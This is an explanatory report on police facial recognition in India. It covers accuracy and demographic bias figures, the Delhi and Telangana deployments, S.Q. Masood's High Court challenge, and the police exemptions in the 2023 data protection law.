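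Audits on Indian faces also reveal little about how often police software confuses one woman with another. In *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya*, Gaurav Jain and Parsheera (2021) ran four commercial tools on photographs of Indian election candidates. The tools got women's gender wrong more often than men's, up to 14.68% of the time, and their age estimates were off by more than ten years in 14.3% to 42.2% of cases. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) found that all five systems it tested were worse at guessing the gender of women from the Global South than of women from the Global North. These results are good reasons to distrust software that guesses things about Indian women from their faces, as the Lucknow cameras were meant to.

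#### Delhi's 2%

The most quoted Indian accuracy figure is for the Delhi Police system. In 2018 the police told the Delhi High Court that the system's accuracy was only 2% and "not good", according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology*. Marda, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, put it at less than 1% in August 2019.

It isn't clear what either figure measured. The police were using the system to trace missing people, so "accuracy" may have meant the share of missing people it found. That share would depend on the photographs as well as the software. If police were looking for 5,000 children and only 100 appeared in any shelter's records, flawless software would find 100, or 2%. The figures don't mean that 98% or 99% of the system's matches were wrong, though that might also have been true.

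The police's 2018 trial produced a very different figure. *Technology helps police identify 3,000 missing children in four days* (Hudson, 2018) reported that the system identified nearly 3,000 of about 45,000 children, or 6.5%. But a year later, according to HuffPost India, a ministry told the High Court that the system mistook boys for girls. Poor records alone can't explain that, so the software, the photographs or both were probably bad. The police may have changed the software since, so these figures are a poor guide to the system today.

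The 80% threshold that Delhi Police disclosed in 2022 has caused similar confusion. In National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused*, Anushka Jain said that treating 80% similarity as a positive identification left "a 20% margin of error". That doesn't follow, because a similarity score is not a probability, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns.

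But Jain was right to be suspicious of the 80% figure. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's software at a threshold of 80%, and it wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with mugshots. Amazon replied that 80% was fine for pictures of hot dogs but not for identifying people. According to the Pulitzer Center, Delhi's software came from another company, Innefu Labs, so its 80% threshold could be stricter or looser than Amazon's. Only a test of that software on Indian faces could show how reliable its matches are at that threshold.

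#### Current error rates

Identity matching has improved enormously. Grother says a recent leading algorithm will find a person essentially every time if the database holds a fairly recent picture and the new image is reasonably good, except in cases such as twins and covered faces. Jain's description of the technology as "riddled with inaccuracies" is out of date for the best products, though nobody outside the police can easily tell whether Indian forces use them.

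False match rates still differ between groups. Grother reports that one algorithm, comparing good photographs of men aged 20 to 35 at a fixed threshold, wrongly matched two men born in India about once in 3,700 comparisons and two men born in Poland about once in 24,000. The Indian rate was more than six times as high. Women are generally falsely matched more often than men. According to NIST, the same algorithm wrongly matched two Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 comparisons.

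Dark skin is only part of the explanation. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which explains some of the gap but not most of it. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false match rates differ between groups even with good photographs, and that one cause can be too few faces from a group in the training data. Skin tone affects missed matches more directly, because cameras underexpose darker faces in poor light.

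A British test comes closer to Indian policing. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined version 5.5 of the Cognitec software that British police use to search custody photographs. Lucknow's control room uses Cognitec too, though possibly another version. The laboratory searched about 180,000 images for people who weren't among them. With the threshold at 0.8, the software wrongly returned somebody at these rates:

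| Person searched for | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian (Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other) | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The false match rate for Asian people was a hundred times the rate for white people. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found the right person in about 92% of searches, compared with almost 100% when the laboratory set no threshold. Police may not accept that loss of correct matches. Wilding and Boffey revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces successfully lobbied to keep a setting they knew to be biased because a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects.

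Newer software can narrow the gap. The Cognitec version dates from 2020, and the company has updated its software several times since. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test on a replacement from another firm, Idemia, reports settings that combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. An Indian police force could ask for the same evidence before it buys. The tender for the national system required only that NIST had tested the vendor, according to Kaul and Joshi, and a NIST test does not certify quality.

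### Who is watched and recorded

An algorithm that treated every group identically could still produce very unequal results. NIST sets out the arithmetic for software that compares each face with every entry on a list:

false matches ≈ people searched × people on the list × false match rate

Suppose the false match rate is one in ten million comparisons for two communities, and the software confuses people only with members of their own community. Police scan 100,000 faces from the first, which has 10,000 people on the list, and get about 100 false matches. They scan 200,000 from the second, which has 30,000 on the list, and get about 600. The software is equally accurate for both, so the sixfold difference comes entirely from where police point the cameras and whose pictures they keep.

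Chandran's September 2023 article for Context was largely about this second kind of bias, although it sometimes did not distinguish it from the first. Shivangi Narayan, who has studied predictive policing in Delhi, said that the databases used to train AI are biased by caste, gender, religion and place of residence. Urvashi Aneja, founding director of the research group Digital Futures Lab, pointed out that people missing from such data are still subject to the systems built on it. Those are mostly problems with training data, where a group suffers because the data include too few of its faces.

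Official data show that police arrest Muslims, Indigenous people and Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, at higher rates than others. Whatever the reasons, these groups suffer from having too many entries in police records, because more entries lead to more facial recognition matches, both right and wrong. Nikita Sonavane, co-founder of the Criminal Justice and Police Accountability Project, said that Indian policing had always been casteist and that a "digital caste panopticon" was now emerging. The information technology ministry did not respond.

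The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy tried to measure such bias in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi*. It mapped ward populations onto police station boundaries and counted areas with few residents per station as over-policed. The 34 areas in the bottom fifth each had fewer than 46,000 people. The Centre set aside 14 that had few civilians or contained important government buildings. Nearly half of the other 20 had a "significant" Muslim presence, meaning a share above the city average of 12.86%. The Centre concluded that police use of facial recognition would "almost inevitably" affect Muslims disproportionately.

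The map is fairly weak support for such a strong conclusion. How much "nearly half" means depends on how many of Delhi's other police areas also exceed the average. Residents per station is also a rough measure, because many traders and shoppers who live elsewhere come to Old Delhi every day. The researchers said that their data couldn't prove that anyone had placed stations to over-police Muslims, and that their camera records were too incomplete to reveal a pattern.

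Asvatha Babu's fieldwork in Tamil Nadu is more direct evidence, though from only one state. Since 2021, patrol officers there have been able to use an app to photograph people they stop and check the photos against a police database. In *India is Building Surveillance Infrastructure on Broken Data and Bad Policing*, Babu (2026) found that data entry staff were told to collect photographs of "bad characters" and "suspects" who weren't involved in any case. Automatic transliteration garbled Tamil names, and rushed staff left fields blank. Some officers told her that they had detained people on instinct even when the app found no match, though her interviews can't establish how common this is.

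Babu also describes Vignesh, a 25-year-old Dalit man. During a traffic stop, a face search matched him, apparently correctly, to a minor pending case. Police chased him, and he died after torture in custody.

### What better algorithms would change

More accurate software would address much of what Anushka Jain said about misidentified pupils and unrecognised patients. It would also help with the complaint about darker-skinned women, especially if police set the threshold for whichever group has the most false matches, as NIST recommends. With that threshold, the software would miss some correct matches in every group, and someone would first have to run the tests on Indian faces.

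Greater accuracy would not provide the guardians' consent that Sugathan found missing, or a law authorising any of these schemes. It also would not tell control room staff why a woman looks upset. The contents of police databases would stay the same, and officers could still ignore a negative result. In the cases that followed the 2020 Delhi riots, more accurate matching might have spared some of the accused, but other evidence would still have been necessary to show what the person in the footage had done.

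More accurate software could also strengthen some of the objections. A system with fewer false alerts lets the same number of officers scan bigger crowds against longer lists. Sugathan's objection to constant surveillance of children applies more strongly to a system that recognises every child correctly.

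## The Telangana lawsuit and the data protection law, 2020 to 2023

### Voters in Kompally

On 22 January 2020 the election commission of Telangana tested facial recognition at ten polling stations in Kompally, near Hyderabad, the state capital. It wanted to stop people from voting under someone else's name. Staff verified voters with a phone app from Telangana State Technology Services, a government agency.

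The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Illegal use of Facial Recognition for Voter Verification in Telangana* summarises the authorities' replies to right to information requests. The agency put the app's average accuracy at 78% and blamed bad lighting and network problems for low results at some stations. It reported 94% accuracy for an earlier scheme to verify pensioners.

If 78% is the share of voters the app recognised, it failed to recognise about 220 in every 1,000, presumably almost all of them genuine. The foundation objected that such failures could stop people from voting. That didn't happen in Kompally, because the commission had ruled out turning anyone away over a failed check, but it could if the checks became compulsory. The figure also doesn't show how many impostors the app would have caught, which was the point of the trial. Staff who saw a failure every few minutes would probably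 soon stop treating failures as a sign of fraud.

The commission cited Article 243-ZA of the Constitution, which puts it in charge of municipal elections, as its legal basis. The foundation replied that this was not a sufficient basis for face checks, an argument similar to Marda's about the Cabinet note. The agency said it had deleted all the data, including the photographs. In late February the commission had not decided whether to use the technology again. Cost was not much of an obstacle, since the trial cost 10,200 rupees (about $140) a station.

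### Masood's photograph

In May 2021, during India's second wave of Covid-19, two police officers in Hyderabad stopped the activist S.Q. Masood as he rode his scooter home with his father-in-law through Shahran, a mostly Muslim neighbourhood. Maktoob's *Activist moves Telangana HC; India's first legal challenge to Facial Recognition Technology* gives the date as 19 May. The officers told the two men to take off their masks. Police photographed Masood without giving him a reason, whereas the Kompally voters had known why officials were checking their faces.

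About a dozen officers were pulling over riders along the road, Masood said in The Record's *Meet the man who sued an Indian state over police facial recognition*. They used a tablet to photograph the two men, the scooter and its number plate. Masood expected a traffic ticket, but none came. He wrote to the police commissioner and then, on 31 May, sent a legal notice that the Internet Freedom Foundation helped him draft, according to The Wire. The police answered neither, and he sued in December.

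In an article for Context on 20 January 2022, Chandran described the suit as the first of its kind in India and a test case for the rest of the country. "I'm concerned that my photo could be matched wrongly," Masood told her, adding that he was Muslim and had worked with minority groups that police often target. He also wanted to know why the officers had taken the picture, who could see it and how they protected it.

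None of the accounts shows that officers ran his picture through facial recognition software. Bar and Bench reported only that he feared this. The accounts differ on whether he uncovered his face. JURIST reported that he refused and that the officers took the picture anyway. If so, the picture may have been hard to match. The number plate would have led them to the scooter's owner either way.

The officers had the means to run a search. Since 2018 the Telangana police have had an app, TSCOP, that compares a photograph with those in a national police database, the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems. The database covers convicted, arrested, wanted and missing people.

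Chandran also reported that Telangana had more than 600,000 CCTV cameras, most of them in Hyderabad. Amnesty International, the Internet Freedom Foundation and Article 19 had called the state "the most surveilled place in the world". Matt Mahmoudi, an AI researcher at Amnesty, said Hyderabad was "on the brink of becoming a total surveillance city" where it was "almost impossible to walk down the street without risking exposure to facial recognition". Anushka Jain said the authorities assumed that round-the-clock surveillance is "necessary and good for us", and hoped the case would alert people who didn't know they were being watched.

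Mahmoudi's remark about exposure is right if it means that police could later search footage of almost any street, but that doesn't mean software was identifying everyone who walked past. Most of the 600,000 cameras probably belonged to shops, offices and residents. In July 2026 the police counted only 2,306 working cameras under their own Safe City project, with another 862 on the way (Srinivas, 2026, *Anand Reviews Safe City Project, Focuses on AI, Smart Surveillance*).

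In the petition, Masood called the use of facial recognition in Telangana "unconstitutional and illegal", arguing that it was unnecessary and disproportionate and lacked safeguards against misuse. Masood asked the High Court to end all police use of the technology in the state. In early January 2022, the court asked the government to respond. C.V. Anand, then Hyderabad's police commissioner, told reporters that month that his force did not infringe anyone's privacy, "as we are not barging into anybody's house to take pictures". He said the police used the technology only on "criminals or suspected criminals".

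### The two sides under the 2017 ruling

Anand gave the High Court a fuller defence in an affidavit, which MediaNama (2023) and South First's *How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance* (2023) described in detail a year later. He said officers compared a face with the national database only when they suspected someone or wanted to check a person's past. He denied any mass tracking and said the software was separate from the city's cameras, although officers could search camera footage in specific cases.

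Anand told a press conference on 21 December 2022 that the Hyderabad police did not use facial recognition at all, because "it amounts to human rights violation". One day earlier, Fortune (2022) had reported that officers could scan pictures against a criminal database through TSCOP. He may have meant only that the police didn't run the software on live cameras because doing so would violate human rights.

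Masood's case is strongest on legality, the requirement in the 2017 privacy ruling that a law authorise the intrusion. Anand cited section 149 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which requires police to prevent serious offences but doesn't obviously let them photograph any passer-by. He also cited the Identification of Prisoners Act of 1920, but Masood was neither a convict nor under arrest. Anand also cited the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, which dates from 2022 and can't have authorised a picture taken in May 2021. Finally, he relied on the Delhi High Court's order about missing children, which concerned a different police force and a different purpose.

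Some of these laws may well cover the photographs in the police database, but they don't obviously cover a person in the street whose face officers compare with those photographs. Rahim has since raised this gap in the Supreme Court.

Anand's remark about barging into houses seems to rest on the idea that photographing someone in the street doesn't intrude on his privacy, so the police need no special law to do it. But the Supreme Court has said that privacy extends to public spaces. An officer who stops a rider, orders him to uncover his face and then photographs him also does more than a passer-by with a camera.

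The police easily meet the requirement of a legitimate aim, since they want to prevent crime and find missing people. Masood's petition argued instead that the benefits were "yet to be proven", which is a point about proportionality. Proportionality depends largely on whom officers choose to photograph. Anand wrote of people "moving under suspicious circumstances", but MediaNama noted that he didn't explain what made anyone suspicious. Anand also said that the state's Covid-19 rules had required checks in 2021. Those rules might explain why officers stopped a rider, but they hardly explain why officers made him take off his mask.

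Srinivas Kodali told South First that police did this mostly to poor people and minorities, and that officers might check the driver of a car but leave the passenger alone. He offered no figures, and the police haven't published any that would show whether he was right.

Proportionality is also a difficulty for Masood because he asks for so much. Photographing riders at random could be disproportionate even if comparing an unidentified body with pictures of missing people is not. A court could therefore refuse to ban the software but order police to stop using it on people they have no reason to suspect.

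Anand said that only authorised officers could use the system and that it automatically logged who searched. That is a real protection, and the log could also answer part of Masood's question, because it should show whether anyone searched for his face that day. The police haven't reported checking it. Masood also has no way to verify what the police have said about deleting photographs. A police official said in 2021 that the force deletes pictures that don't match, and Anand told Fortune that it erased photographs of traffic and mask offenders once a court no longer needed them.

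### After the affidavit

The case was last reported on in March 2023, when the Foundation described it as ongoing. The Supreme Court may settle the question of legality first, since it agreed in August 2026 to hear Rahim's challenge. Jain (2026), in *Facial Recognition Tool Only Captures Persons Having Criminal Records At Protests*, reports that Delhi Police have offered a defence in that challenge much like the one Anand gave reporters in 2022.

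Anand now heads the entire state police. On 28 October 2026 he launched face search apps that draw on more than 980,000 photographs and return a match in about 15 seconds (MK, 2026, *Telangana DGP launches CID portal, jail-release tracker and face-recognition app*). If each comparison had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, someone not in the database would have about a 62% chance of matching a person in it. The police would need a much stricter match threshold than that, and they have not disclosed the one they use.

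Hyderabad's police also plan to use facial recognition on crowds. In August 2026, the current commissioner, V.C. Sajjanar, said that cameras on new command vehicles would count people and "identify offenders through facial recognition" (Farooq, 2026, *Hyderabad Police To Roll Out AI Command Centres*). That means checking everyone in view, as at Jantar Mantar, which is hard to reconcile with Anand's statement to the High Court that officers used the tool only on people they suspected.

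A recent ruling from the same High Court may help Masood, although it concerns paper files. In November 2026 Justice N. Tukaramji quashed a "rowdy sheet", a file that police open on someone they regard as a habitual troublemaker, and issued guidelines for opening and reviewing others. He held that past criminal cases alone can't justify police surveillance (James, 2026, *Past Criminal Cases Alone Can't Justify Police Surveillance*). If police need more than past cases to justify watching someone, they should find it harder to justify photographing a person who was only riding past.

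### Khadeer Khan

In January 2023 police in Hyderabad arrested Khadeer Khan over a street theft of jewellery, saying he looked like a man in CCTV footage. They released him a few days later, and he died while being treated for injuries allegedly suffered in custody. K. Saidulu, a deputy superintendent, said the police had followed procedure and had released Khan once they ruled him out.

The Foundation reported the case that March in a story that The Christian Science Monitor published as *Can public trust endure in India amid high surveillance?* Masood said the case had "exposed just how harmful" the misuse of CCTV and facial recognition could be. The story contains no evidence that software made the match, and the police explanation is consistent with an officer watching the footage and thinking he recognised someone. Khan's arrest is therefore evidence about cameras and how police treat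 a resemblance, but not about facial recognition.

### The law that campaigners asked for

In 2019 Marda and others complained to Foundation reporters that India had no data protection law. By January 2022 a bill was before Parliament, but Jain told Chandran that it would not give people the protection they needed. "It doesn't talk about surveillance," she said. The bill also exempted government use, so it would do little for someone the police had photographed.

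PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2023* (2023) traces the bill to a committee of experts under Justice B.N. Srikrishna, which the government set up in 2017. The committee reported in July 2018, and the government introduced the Personal Data Protection Bill in December 2019. A joint parliamentary committee took two years to report on it. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022 and released a new draft that November. Parliament received the final bill in August 2023 and had passed it by 11 August.

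#### The exemptions

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) lets the state process personal data without consent on several grounds. Under section 7(c), these include "any function under any law for the time being in force in India" and national security.

Section 17(1)(c) matters more for policing. It covers data processed "in the interest of prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of any offence" (ICAI, *Section 17. Exemptions*) or of a breach of any law. It removes every right the Act gives individuals and nearly every duty it places on whoever holds their data, though the holder must still take reasonable security measures.

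Section 17(2)(a) lets the central government exempt a whole state body from almost all of the Act just by issuing a notification, on grounds such as "security of the State" or "maintenance of public order". *Surveillance without statute*, by the law graduate Akshat Singh in Bar and Bench, argues that Parliament should limit this power to what is necessary and proportionate. *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), by the law firm ELP, argues that the government should have to give reasons.

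The 2025 Rules under the Act also let the state demand personal data from others for purposes that include national security, according to DPDP Wiki's *Seventh Schedule* (2025). In a city where private owners probably run most of the cameras, this power could matter as much as the police's own recordings.

In its official explainer, *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), the government's Press Information Bureau defends the framework in general terms, as one that places "equal weight on individual rights and lawful data processing". A stronger argument for the policing exemption is that police can't sensibly ask a suspect for consent, and that a suspect with a right to see his file could find out about an investigation and destroy the evidence. European law also allows police to withhold such information, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The Indian clause has no such limit,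 so it also covers people who aren't under investigation.

#### What is in force

The explainer also called the Rules the "full operationalisation" of the Act. This was premature because the government notified the Rules in November 2025 but set the Act's provisions to take effect in stages.

| Start date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board and an amendment to the Right to Information Act |
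| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, which handle people's consent on their behalf |
| 13 May 2027 | Rules on consent, individual rights, the exemptions, complaints and penalties |

The Data Protection Board, which is to hear complaints, has existed on paper since November 2025. A ministry official said that its appointments "had not been finalised" as of 14 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The board still had no members that day, one day after would-be consent managers could begin applying to it.

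The amendment to the Right to Information Act, by contrast, took effect immediately. It bars the release of personal information about public officials even when releasing it might serve a larger public interest, according to Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (2025). It shouldn't stop anyone from asking how accurate a polling station app was, but it would probably make it harder to get the names of officers who searched a face database.

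#### Could Masood use the Act?

As of December 2026, Masood can't use the Act to find out what happened to his photograph, because the right of access in section 11 does not take effect until May 2027.

After that, he would have the beginnings of a reasonable case. The Act covers digital data about an identifiable person, and a picture of a man beside his number plate surely qualifies. It also covers the police, because it treats the state as a "person" that can hold data. The picture's age needn't matter. Storage is a form of processing, so the police will be processing the photograph in May 2027 if they still have it. If they have deleted it, there may be nothing left for him to see.

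Masood would probably have no right of access, because section 11 applies to organisations to which a person has given consent, and he gave none. Even if he had the right, the police could say they took his picture to prevent crime, and section 17(1)(c) would then remove it. He could reply that photographing riders at random does not prevent crime, but the police would have the easier argument. The clause requires only that the processing be "in the interest of" prevention, while the neighbouring clauses on legal claims and courts require it to be "necessary".

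If the picture leaked, his legal position would improve only slightly. The police would still have had a duty to keep it secure, but the exemption would free them from the separate duty to tell him about the leak.

His High Court case is still the better route. Exempting police from data protection rules doesn't give them legal authority to photograph people, so the Act leaves Anand's defence weak on legality. The judges could also order the police to check the search log and say what happened to the picture, without waiting for May 2027 or for anyone to join the board.
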